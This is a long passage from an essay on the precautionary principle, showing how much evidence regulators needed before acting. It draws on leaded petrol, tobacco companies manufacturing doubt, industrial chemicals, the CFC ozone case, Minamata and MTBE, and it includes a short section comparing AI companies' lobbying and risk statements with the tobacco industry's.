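In the 1980s the British government asked a panel of scientists whether the evidence proved that lead was doing children "obvious harm". In 1988 they answered that the results were consistent with a small effect on test scores, but that they could not conclude lead was definitely harmful at the levels found in cities. Whether that answer supported acting or waiting depended on whether policy required proof of harm or only reasonable grounds for concern.

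The European Environment Agency's percentage scale of proof has five levels, each with examples from governments, courts or households:

| Strength of evidence | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 90–99% | A manufacturer's proof, under a Swedish law of 1973, that a suspect chemical is safe |
| Strong | 65–90% | "Sufficient scientific evidence" for a health-based trade restriction under World Trade Organization rules |
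| Moderate | 33–65% | The 1995 finding by the UN's climate panel that, on the balance of evidence, people were changing the climate |
| Weak | 10–33% | "Available pertinent information" for a provisional trade restriction |
| Very weak | 1–10% | A household's decision to insure against fire |

The Swedish law let regulators restrict a chemical on weak evidence of harm but required very strong evidence of safety from a manufacturer that wanted to keep selling it, roughly the opposite of Kehoe's rule.

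The percentages are only rough translations of legal phrases. The agency also lists statistical significance under "very strong", which could mislead readers, because passing the usual one-in-20 test does not make a hazard 95 per cent likely to be real. A study can also fail to find a significant result when the hazard is real. In *Science for precautionary decision-making*, Grandjean (2013) therefore proposes that researchers ask how large the harm might be and whether they are confident enough of it to start a public decision.

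### Weighing the cost of action against the expected loss

Fire insurance suggests a way to choose the level of proof. A fire is unlikely, but people buy insurance because the premium is small and a fire could ruin them. The same reasoning can be put into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a product is harmful, *L* the loss that acting now would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of acting, including any benefits that people give up. Those who act pay *C* whether or not the product is harmful. Those who do nothing face an average loss of *p* times *L*. Acting is therefore the better choice, on average, when

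*pL* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *L* gives *p* > *C*/*L*. The confidence needed is the cost of acting as a share of the loss avoided.

Suppose that replacing a suspect additive would cost refiners $50 million and, if the additive is harmful, prevent $1 billion of damage. If regulators are 10 per cent confident that it is harmful, the expected damage is $100 million, so replacing it is worthwhile, as it would be at any confidence above 5 per cent. If replacement instead cost $400 million and would prevent $500 million of damage, regulators who were 60 per cent confident should not yet act, because the expected damage would be only $300 million. They would need to be more than 80 per cent confident. The American judge Learned Hand used much the same formula in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner had been negligent.

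An error about the cost of acting, *C*, can matter as much as an error about the medical evidence. In 1973 the EPA estimated that reducing lead in petrol would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day. A full-page industry advertisement put the figure at one million. If the harm from lead were equivalent to losing 1.5 million barrels a day, action would require 2 per cent confidence in that harm on the EPA's figure and 67 per cent on the industry's.

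The formula is less useful when nobody can reliably estimate *p*, although regulators may only need to know whether *p* is above or below *C*/*L*. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. With leaded petrol, refiners and drivers would have paid most of the cost of acting, while children suffered much of the harm from waiting. Waiting can still be sensible if research will soon settle the question and the damage is reversible. But in 1926 the government had left the research to the industry, and lead from exhausts would stay in the soil for centuries.

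### Can scientists leave the cost of error to others?

Kehoe presented his rule as a preference for facts, but facts alone cannot determine how much evidence is enough. As the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953, evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain, so scientists who accept one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued, as Bradford Hill later would, that the strength of evidence required should depend on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should be much more confident that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. How serious a mistake is depends partly on what people value, so Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work.

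Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They could report how probable each one is and let others weigh the consequences. In terms of the formula, scientists would supply *p* and politicians would supply *L* and *C*. Rudner had already considered this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10 per cent has accepted the claim that it is 10 per cent, and must have judged the evidence for that claim good enough.

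Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make before they calculate any probability. One of her examples was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and disagreed about how many showed cancer. If they count borderline slides as cancer, they are more likely to cause needless regulation but less likely to miss a real hazard. Scientists still face this choice under Jeffrey's division of labour, but they can reduce the problem by publishing how they classified the doubtful cases.

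Douglas also argued that values can affect how much evidence a scientist requires but cannot replace evidence. Hayhurst seems to have ignored that distinction. A week before the 1925 conference, he wrote privately that he agreed with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". That fear was a reason to require strong evidence before banning leaded petrol, but it did not justify telling public health doctors, as he had in an unsigned editorial, that observations supported the petrol's "complete safety".

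### The cost of banning useful products

Hayhurst's worry about progress is still the best objection to acting on weak evidence. He pointed out that the argument against lead would apply to many other hazards of modern life. A government that banned every suspect product would also ban many useful ones, and most of the resulting harm would go uncounted. The father of a worker who died at a lead plant could complain to reporters, but the family of a patient who dies because regulators delayed a good drug may never learn that the drug existed.

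The losses could be large. Suppose regulators ban 100 products, each with a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, and each ban costs $50 million in lost benefits, for a total of $5 billion. About ten of the products would have been harmful. If each of those would have caused $200 million of damage, the bans avoid only about $2 billion. The public would be about $3 billion worse off, although the regulators could point to ten real dangers they had prevented.

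But those bans would have failed the test *pL* > *C*, because the expected loss was 10 per cent of $200 million, or $20 million, less than the $50 million cost. The formula supports action on weak evidence only when acting costs little compared with the possible loss. It is harder to estimate the benefits of a product that nobody has been able to use, and legislators face the same problem when they argue over how much evidence an AI law needs.

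Banning a product that has a substitute means losing only the product's advantage over that substitute. Frank Howard of Ethyl told the 1925 conference that motor fuels were essential to civilisation and that tetraethyl lead was an "apparent gift of God". Yet in 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol with 30 per cent alcohol, and had praised alcohol for preventing knock. He also said that making enough alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. So lead was probably cheaper, but banning it would not have meant giving up powerful engines.

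Companies that face a ban also have a reason to exaggerate its cost. In Germany, people feared that reducing lead in petrol would be expensive for the whole economy, but the costs seem to have been insignificant, according to a panel in Needleman and Gee's chapter. The European Environment Agency also argues that precaution can encourage innovation, especially with well-designed regulations or taxes. That is plausible for a petrol additive, but it would not help a patient waiting for a drug with no substitute.

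Regulators can also restrict a product without banning it, and tighten the restrictions as evidence of harm grows. British Nuclear Fuels took a similar approach in its 1984 compensation scheme for workers exposed to radiation, which made partial payments when the probability that radiation had caused an illness was between 20 and 50 per cent, and full payments above that. In 1925 the government could have allowed leaded petrol in a few cities and paid independent doctors to monitor the residents. New York City kept its ban for more than three years, so its residents could have served as the comparison group.

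## Tobacco smoke and the manufacture of doubt

Cigarette companies insisted, as Kehoe had about leaded petrol, that nobody had proved their product harmful, and they campaigned for about half a century to make the evidence look incomplete. This was manufactured doubt, a deliberate effort by an interested party to make evidence of harm look weaker or more disputed than it is. Intent is usually hard to establish, because a company that attacks a study may honestly think the study is bad. Historians can establish it for tobacco because whistle-blowers and lawsuits in the 1990s made millions of pages of the companies' internal documents public.

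### The plan of 1953

The Argentinian cancer specialist Angel Roffo produced skin tumours in rabbits with tobacco tar in 1931. Five years later the American doctor Alton Ochsner saw nine cases of lung cancer in six months, after 20 years without one. In 1950 Austin Bradford Hill and Richard Doll, who later studied the Rochdale asbestos workers, reported that lung cancer patients in London hospitals were more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers. In late 1953 American researchers announced that cigarette tar caused skin cancer in mice, and newspapers covered the finding.

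In December 1953 the heads of most of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not harmful, and promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. In public they described the committee's work as independent. *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* (Bero, 2013) reports that internal papers from the company Brown & Williamson give another purpose, to convince the public that the hazards were unproven.

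A promise of research suited this purpose because it sounded responsible and let the companies say the question was open for as long as the research continued. The question was partly open in 1954, since some independent scientists still doubted the link. But the companies kept calling it open long after the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer. Brown & Williamson summarized the policy as "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

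### Research that pointed elsewhere

The council had a scientific board of respected researchers, but some of its money bypassed the board. From 1966 the industry's lawyers took over many funding decisions, and between 1972 and 1991 the council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects". Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, Ernest Pepples, wrote in a 1978 memo that these projects helped find scientists who might testify for the industry in court or before legislators.

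Law firms that represented the companies also paid for research directly, including work on whether genes, stress or low-protein diets affected health. Even accurate findings could help the companies. If stress makes people ill, a lawyer can suggest that stress, not cigarettes, harmed a particular smoker.

In the 1970s the companies began to worry about passive smoking, or breathing other people's smoke, because restrictions on where people could smoke would reduce sales. In 1978 a polling firm advised them that the long-term "antidote" was to develop and publicise medical evidence that passive smoking was harmless. The firm assumed this answer before anyone had done the research. Philip Morris proposed teams of scientists and lawyers around the world, and the notes of a 1988 meeting in London describe their task as "to keep the controversy alive".

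That year three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which awarded two kinds of grant. Outside scientists reviewed one kind, and 70 per cent of those projects concerned indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives approved the other kind, and almost two-thirds of those projects concerned tobacco smoke, though most measured people's exposure to it rather than its effects on their health. Bero suggests that the externally reviewed projects gave the centre credibility, while those approved by executives produced material for official hearings. One study from the centre concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking. A congressional subcommittee later found that the study's data had been altered and fabricated.

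The companies also hid unwelcome results. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970, and executives in the United States decided which of its findings to release. They withheld evidence that the smoke rising from a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. This is stronger evidence of bad faith than the grants are, because the company was disputing a danger that its own experiments pointed to.

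A study in Japan shows how hidden control could affect a result. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama had reported that passive smoking was associated with lung cancer, and his study became the one most cited at hearings on smoking restrictions. The industry objected that some of the "non-smoking" wives in such studies had really smoked. The objection was reasonable, since smokers often marry each other, and a few secret smokers among the wives of smokers would make passive smoking look more dangerous than it was.

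The companies paid for a new study to support the objection. Japanese scientists were its named investigators, but the law firm Covington & Burling managed it, and an industry consultant was the only author when it was published in 1995. Yano, one of the Japanese investigators, had kept the original data. He later reported that the published analysis left out data that did not support the objection, and that the full data changed the conclusion.

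### What paid reviewers concluded

Officials and doctors rarely read every study on a subject, so they depend on review articles that sum up the evidence. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 such reviews and checked whether their authors had links to the tobacco industry.

| Authors' link to the tobacco industry | Reviews finding passive smoking not harmful | Reviews finding it harmful |
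|---|---|---|
| Link found | 29 | 2 |
| No link found | 10 | 65 |

The odds that a review by linked authors would find no harm were 29 to 2, or 14.5. For other authors they were 10 to 65, or about 0.15. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 94. After adjustment for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review, the ratio was 88.4, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is wide mainly because only two linked reviews found harm, but even the lower end would indicate a very strong association.

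Linked authors found no harm in 94 per cent of their reviews and other authors in 13 per cent, so linked authors were about seven times as likely to find no harm. Bero's later chapter describes the odds ratio of 88 more or less as if it meant 88 times as likely, which is incorrect.

The study can't show whether money changed anyone's mind. The companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to write. Either way, they increased the number of sceptical reviews, and a reader who counted opinions would have thought experts were more divided than they were. Checking the quality of the articles would not have helped much, because quality did not predict their conclusions.

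### Attacks on methods and on the rules

When the EPA drafted an assessment of passive smoking, it received 107 submissions from the public. In 69 of these, commenters called its conclusions invalid, and 49 of the 69 came from people with links to the tobacco industry. They relied heavily on conference articles that had not been peer reviewed and that the industry had often sponsored. Some of their criticisms were valid, and the EPA improved its report in response, but answering so many comments probably delayed it. The final version, in 1992, classed secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer in humans.

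Philip Morris then tried to change what counted as evidence. It campaigned for "good epidemiological practices", a set of standards that studies of disease in human populations would have to meet before officials could use them. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had written the first draft. Under Philip Morris's version, officials would disregard any study that found that exposure less than doubled the risk.

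A fixed cut-off excludes even large and careful studies if the increase in risk they find is too small. Caution about small increases is defensible, because a modest error in a study can produce one, but a small increase can also harm many people if exposure is common. A European study published in 1998 found that lung cancer was 16 per cent more frequent among non-smokers married to smokers. Suppose that 1,000 people in such marriages would have developed the disease without exposure to smoke. An increase of 16 per cent adds 160 cases, but the proposed rule would disregard the evidence unless smoke added at least 1,000.

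The European Union never adopted this standard. British American Tobacco also worked through a Brussels think tank and recruited oil, chemical and drug companies to ask for "structured risk assessment" in European policy-making. Its managers expected strict rules on evidence to prevent smoking bans. TobaccoTactics' *Influencing Science* says that the industry failed to control the criteria for scientific proof. But according to a panel in Bero's chapter, the lobbying contributed to treaty changes in 1997 that required the European Commission to consult widely and to keep the burden of new policies on business low. The company called these changes "an important victory".

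Lobbying in the United States led to two laws. One, passed in 1998, let anyone request the data behind federally funded research, and the other set standards for the information that federal agencies publish. The first law did not apply to research that companies had paid for, so Philip Morris could obtain and reanalyse its critics' data without releasing its own.

### Four other industries

Beryllium is a light metal used in nuclear weapons, and its dust can cause an incurable lung disease. In 1948 two advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission chose a workplace limit of 2 micrograms per cubic metre of air while sharing a taxi. The limit almost eliminated the acute form of the disease, but chronic cases continued to appear. *Beryllium's 'public relations problem'* (Michaels and Monforton, 2013) describes how the main American producer, Brush Wellman, defended the limit. In 1989 Merril Eisenbud,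 one of the two advisers and by then a consultant to Brush Wellman, told the company that he could no longer defend it. In its plan for 1991, the company still called the limit safe and "fundamental to our product liability defense".

Brush Wellman took advice from Hill & Knowlton, which had earlier worked for the tobacco companies. If a worker fell ill, Brush Wellman assumed that he must at some time have breathed more than the limit allowed, so no case of illness could count as evidence that the limit was too high. By 1999, with hundreds of cases known, the company was instead arguing that scientists did not yet know enough to set a better limit. It hired the consultancy Exponent, which helped to organise a conference whose published summary recommended waiting for more research.

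The US Department of Energy went ahead that year and required protection for its own workers at a tenth of the old level. Other American workers waited until 2017, when a US Department of Labor rule cut their limit to 0.2 micrograms. Michaels was in charge of that rule and had led the Energy Department's work, so he is writing about his own opponents, although he quotes their memos at length. The new rule drew on a model standard that the industry had helped to write.

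The makers of vinyl chloride, the gas from which PVC plastic is made, relied more on secrecy. Soffritti, Sass and colleagues report in *Vinyl chloride* (2013) that a Dow toxicologist privately warned in 1959 that exposure at the usual limit of 500 parts per million would cause "appreciable injury" to full-time workers. In 1972 American companies signed an agreement to keep confidential new research by Cesare Maltoni in Italy, who had found cancers in animals that breathed 250 parts per million. In January 1973 a US government institute ordered companies to hand over everything relevant to the gas's hazards, but they did not disclose his result.

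Manufacturers also sold the gas as a propellant for hair spray. According to an industry memo reproduced in PBS's *The Program*, compensation laws limited what a company might owe its own workers, but its liability to people who used aerosols was "essentially unlimited". Allied Chemical considered leaving the aerosol market in March 1973 because sales were small and it could face large lawsuits.

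The secrecy ended in January 1974, when the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich told the government that workers at one plant had died of a liver cancer so rare that the country had only about two dozen cases a year. Within months regulators had cut the exposure limit to 50 parts per million and then to one. The industry warned that the rule could cost $90 billion and eliminate two million jobs, then sued and lost. Companies met the standard quickly, at a cost of $278 million. Such a rare cancer in one group of workers was much harder to explain away than lung cancer in smokers, because people who have never smoked also get lung cancer.

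Exxon's own scientists studied climate change. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the company's forecasts from 1977 to 2003 with later temperatures. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average they projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as independent scientists did. Yet in 2000 ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". The company denies that it misled the public. Its scientists published some of this work in journals, so the stronger complaint is that Exxon told the public something different from what its scientists told other scientists, rather than that it simply hid what it knew.

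The makers of PFAS, long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans and stain-resistant fabrics, kept more of their findings to themselves. In *The Devil They Knew* (2023), Gaber, Bero and Woodruff examined documents from DuPont and 3M. DuPont knew by 1961 that these chemicals enlarged rats' livers, and by 1970 that one of them, called C8, was "highly toxic when inhaled". Around 1980 it learned that two of eight pregnant workers exposed to C8 had had babies with birth defects. Two cases were too few to prove a cause, but they were a good reason to examine more workers and warn those at risk. DuPont did not publish the finding. In 2005 it agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle charges that it had withheld information about C8 from the EPA.

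### What lawsuits uncover and what they miss

Almost all of this history is known because of litigation. American courts can order a company to give its opponents relevant internal papers, and the 1998 tobacco settlements also required companies to make theirs public. Published studies would have shown that industry funding was associated with certain conclusions, but only the memos could show who chose the projects and what they hoped to get.

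Tobacco companies learned to prepare for lawsuits. In 1986 a Brown & Williamson lawyer advised that the firm's sister companies abroad should "cease producing information" that would help people suing Brown & Williamson. Lawyers also took part in research so that the companies could claim legal privilege over the results. Some released documents are still partly blacked out, including those that would explain what British American Tobacco meant by structured risk assessment.

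Most industries have no such archive. Bero thinks other corporations use similar methods, and the cases above support that, but they come from industries that were sued by people who had already been hurt. We can't tell from them how many companies acted promptly on bad news about a product, since those companies had less reason to end up in court. Soffritti and colleagues add that no-fault compensation schemes, which pay victims without a trial, could cut off access to company papers unless governments find another way to obtain them.

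### Whether AI companies do the same

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argue that large technology companies, like tobacco companies, fund universities to appear responsible, to influence which questions researchers ask and to find academics who will be useful to them. At four leading universities, more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. Outside researchers may also need these companies' data and computing power, so they could depend on the industry even without a grant.

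Tobacco companies used these methods too, but funding research doesn't by itself show that technology companies have the same purpose. Technology companies also pay for research to get better products and future employees. To show that a company manufactured doubt, critics would need evidence that it privately found a danger and publicly disputed it, as with the German laboratory's results.

Tobacco companies made heavy use of public comments on proposed rules, so these comments are one place to look for a similar campaign. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. They counted the sources each comment cited to test the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except private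 individuals. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Businesses were not reliably more likely than others to cite their own work.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. This conclusion seems right but narrow. They did not measure whether comments changed any policy, and they counted trade associations separately from the companies they often represent. They also note that companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. A company can delay a rule without citing anything, by asking for more evidence first, as Casper and colleagues argued about AI in 2025.

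AI developers differ from cigarette companies mainly in that they often publicise the dangers of their products themselves. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that if AI companies were not open about the risks of AI, they might end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them. But Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models, which strict licensing rules would hold back. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic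 in 2025 of using "fear-mongering" to capture regulators.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made a little private evidence public. In May 2015, before the company existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, and in that case it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email makes it unlikely that Altman invented the fear later to sell a product or win favourable rules. It also shows that he was thinking about competitors from the beginning, so both readings can be true of the same executive.

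Even a company whose warnings are sincere may not disclose everything it knows. In July 1973 vinyl chloride makers met US officials and told them about an experiment in which rats developed cancer at 30,000 parts per million, 60 times the permitted limit. They did not mention Maltoni's animals, which had developed cancer at half the limit. An AI company could likewise warn of extinction while keeping quiet about a fault in a product people already use.

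## The ozone layer and what experts failed to look for

Tobacco and vinyl chloride companies hid dangers they knew about, but for more than 40 years nobody, including the manufacturers, knew that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer. The European Environment Agency calls CFCs "a very strong candidate for ignorance", and they are the clearest case in its two volumes of a harm that nobody could have identified when the product went on sale.

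### Why CFCs seemed safe

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind leaded petrol, helped develop CFCs for refrigerators in 1928. The refrigerants of the time, such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, were poisonous or flammable, and leaks had killed people in their homes. In 1930 Midgley showed a meeting of chemists that the new gas was neither poisonous nor flammable by breathing it in and blowing out a candle with it. The demonstration was fair, but it covered only the dangers of the older refrigerants.

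Manufacturers later also put CFCs into spray cans and plastic foams. *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), reports that releases of the two most common CFCs grew from insignificant amounts in the 1950s to more than 700,000 tonnes a year in the early 1970s.

Around that time the British scientist James Lovelock measured one of these gases in the air over the Atlantic and found it even far from any factory. He wrote in 1973 that its presence posed "no conceivable hazard". Few people knew more about CFCs in the atmosphere, so his mistake is good evidence that the ignorance was societal and that no better-informed expert was being ignored.

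### The chlorine cycle

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, heard about Lovelock's measurements and wondered what eventually happened to the gas. He and a younger colleague, Mario Molina, published their answer in June 1974.

CFCs do not dissolve in rain and react with almost nothing near the ground, so they last for decades, and winds slowly carry them up into the stratosphere. There they meet strong ultraviolet light, which the ozone layer keeps from reaching the air below. The light breaks chlorine atoms off the CFC molecules, and each chlorine atom then takes part in two reactions:

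Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, a loose oxygen atom combines with the one the chlorine took, which frees the chlorine to react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it. The loss matters because ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

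CFCs reached the ozone layer because of the same chemical stability that made them safe in a kitchen. Chemists could not have worked this out in 1930, but they probably could have in 1972. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, a short chronology, dates the first fears for the ozone layer to 1970 and 1971, when the concern was supersonic airliners such as Concorde. In 1970 Paul Crutzen described a similar cycle in which nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. Molina and Rowland found the danger soon after the necessary chemistry was known, once somebody had thought to ask where the gas went.

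### The hole and the satellite

Several governments acted on Molina and Rowland's prediction before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, Canada and some Nordic countries took similar steps, and the European Community adopted a voluntary limit on production in 1979. These are unusually clear examples of governments acting on a proposed mechanism alone, so the European Environment Agency is too sweeping when it says that regulators neglected the problem until firm evidence of actual effects appeared.

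The effort then stalled. The chemical company DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered the ozone layer, a promise much like Robert Kehoe's about leaded petrol. According to the journalist Linden, DuPont spent $15 million on substitutes in the late 1970s but almost stopped the work after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, because it no longer expected further regulation. The science also seemed less alarming for a while. Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that about 16 per cent of the ozone would eventually be lost, but in 1984 they estimated only 2 to 4 per cent.

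In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a much larger loss that had already happened. Their station at Halley Bay had measured ozone since the 1950s, and its reading in the Antarctic spring had fallen by about a third, from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. That is equivalent to a layer of pure ozone at ground level thinning from about three millimetres to two. The station's measurements were not intended to detect damage from CFCs, and the European Environment Agency calls their success "hardly a reassuring reflection" on deliberate monitoring.

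NASA's satellite had also detected the ozone loss, and its computers had kept the readings, although in the popular version they threw them away. According to the European Environment Agency, a satellite programme had detected major depletion, but scientists considered the results suspect and set them aside. This leaves out the scientists' efforts to check the readings. The software marked any reading below 180 Dobson units as a probable error, because nobody had ever recorded so little ozone. By the NASA scientists' own later accounts, they noticed in 1984 that the marked readings clustered over Antarctica. They checked them against a ground station at the South Pole, which was reporting much more ozone, and only later learned that the station's figures were wrong. They were preparing to present the low readings at a conference in August 1985 when Farman's paper appeared. Their maps then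 confirmed that the loss extended over the whole continent.

NASA's error was a delay in examining surprising data, and it could recover because the data still existed. A limit based on past experience is a sensible way to catch faulty readings, but it works poorly for monitoring unprecedented events unless somebody regularly checks the readings the software has flagged.

The hole also surprised Molina and Rowland, who had correctly warned that chlorine would destroy ozone but, like everyone else, had not foreseen such severe losses. The reaction cycle they described in 1974 needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the part of the stratosphere where the hole forms, and they had predicted a gradual loss at greater heights. Over Antarctica, clouds form in the extreme cold of winter, and reactions on their particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones. When sunlight returns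 in spring, the ozone collapses within weeks. Mégie (2006) describes this as a non-linear effect, meaning the damage was out of proportion to the gradual rise in chlorine.

### Thirteen years to a treaty

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 13 years after the first warning. The original treaty required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs, and they did not agree to a complete phase-out until 1990, so by a stricter measure the lag was 16 years. Either lag is much shorter than Britain's on asbestos, which was at least 71 years.

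The delay between warning and action was short for several reasons. Molina and Rowland had proposed a mechanism that other chemists could test in a laboratory, so nobody had to wait 20 years for cancers to appear. Spray cans were a large source of CFCs, and pumps and other propellants were cheap alternatives. A few companies made the gases, and the largest of them could hope to sell the replacements. DuPont supported international limits from 1986. In March 1988, after an international panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The damage also threatened citizens of the countries that made the gases, whereas asbestos and DBCP mostly hurt workers with little influence.

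The ozone hole frightened the public, but it cannot explain the treaty by itself, because scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole when the negotiations ended. Negotiators accepted large cuts based on a theory, some laboratory work and a strong suspicion.

Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, thought that the world had escaped "by good fortune rather than good judgement". Mégie argues that earlier action would have prevented the problem, or eased it sooner, at a relatively modest extra cost. The years after 1980 support both views. Governments had a credible warning and a company had begun work on substitutes, but little more happened until researchers at a station in Antarctica reported their measurements.

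The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continue. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the United Nations weather agency (WMO), reports these dates. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

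The size of the ozone hole varies too much from year to year for a single year to show the trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but NOAA (2026) ranked the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. NOAA scientists attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. They estimated that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

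More worryingly, the treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals used as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that this use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study published that April, which found that the use had grown by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent was escaping. At that rate, recovery at middle latitudes could take about seven years longer.

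### Minamata and the placenta

Before the 1970s, nobody knew that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. More often, a blind spot is a gap in one profession's knowledge that somebody outside it can fill.

In 1961, a mother in Minamata told Masazumi Harada, a doctor who later became a leading authority on Minamata disease, that she believed her younger son had absorbed mercury from her before he was born. Her two sons, aged nine and five, had exactly the same symptoms. Doctors said that the elder had Minamata disease but the younger had cerebral palsy, because he had been ill from birth and had never eaten fish. While pregnant, she had eaten the same fish as her husband, who died of the disease. Experts dismissed her idea because they believed the placenta would protect the child. In a passage that the European Environment Agency quotes, Harada recalled taking it for "the fancy of an amateur".

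Another researcher, Shoji Kitamura, had already suggested in 1959 that the poison might reach babies through the placenta or their mothers' milk. The number of cases also supported this. Of 188 children born in the three most polluted areas between 1955 and 1958, 13 had severe symptoms like those of cerebral palsy. At Japan's national rate, there would have been about one case at most. Yet when mothers asked for help with medical bills, officials told them they would have to wait until some of the children had died and pathologists had examined them. Two autopsies eventually confirmed the poisoning, and in December 1962 the authorities recognised 17 children as patients.

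*The Global Lessons of Minamata Disease* (Harada, 2005) calls this the first known disease in which a poison crossed the placenta and caused abnormalities in the foetus. The claim may hold for that exact kind of damage, but it makes the doctors' belief sound more reasonable than it was. Since the nineteenth century, doctors had linked miscarriages and stillbirths to women's work with lead. In November 1961, a year before the official diagnosis, doctors in Germany and Australia were linking the sedative thalidomide to deformed limbs in newborn babies. Specialists in other kinds of poisoning knew of precedents that would have made the mother's crucial observation believable.

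### MTBE and the water supply

MTBE replaced lead as the additive that prevented engine knock. Oil companies began producing it in Europe in 1973 and in the United States in 1979. Refiners used much more of it after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, because the oxygen it contains helps petrol burn completely. *The fuel additive MTBE*, a leaflet from Britain's Environment Agency, says that industry and regulators, particularly American ones, saw such additives as the best way to reduce the environmental effects of petrol. They were evidently thinking only of exhaust emissions.

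Petrol also leaks from underground tanks. MTBE dissolves easily in water, moves about as fast as the groundwater and breaks down very slowly there. People can taste or smell tiny amounts of it. In late 1995 Santa Monica, California, detected it in a drinking-water well. The city lost 71 per cent of its local supply and had to spend $3.5 million a year on water from elsewhere. In Maine, petrol from a single car accident contaminated more than 20 household wells.

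Water chemists had the relevant knowledge decades before the first published warnings about MTBE, which date from 1990. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës, in *MTBE in petrol as a substitute for lead*, point out that a 1954 study had shown how poorly bacteria break down ethers, the chemical family that includes MTBE, and that this was in a textbook by 1960. They found no document from the time that applied it to MTBE. In 1990 Erik Arvin, a Danish professor, told Denmark's environmental protection agency that MTBE might threaten groundwater. The agency replied, in effect, that tanks seldom leaked and that petrol components rarely turned up in groundwater. The other components were a poor guide to MTBE, which is far more soluble than most of them and lasts longer.

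The law had the same gap. From 1981 the European Community required companies to submit data on new chemicals, and a persistent one could be classed as dangerous to the environment. MTBE was exempt as an existing substance because it was already on the market. University researchers in California later blamed agencies that each dealt with only air, land or water.

### BSE and the veterinary view

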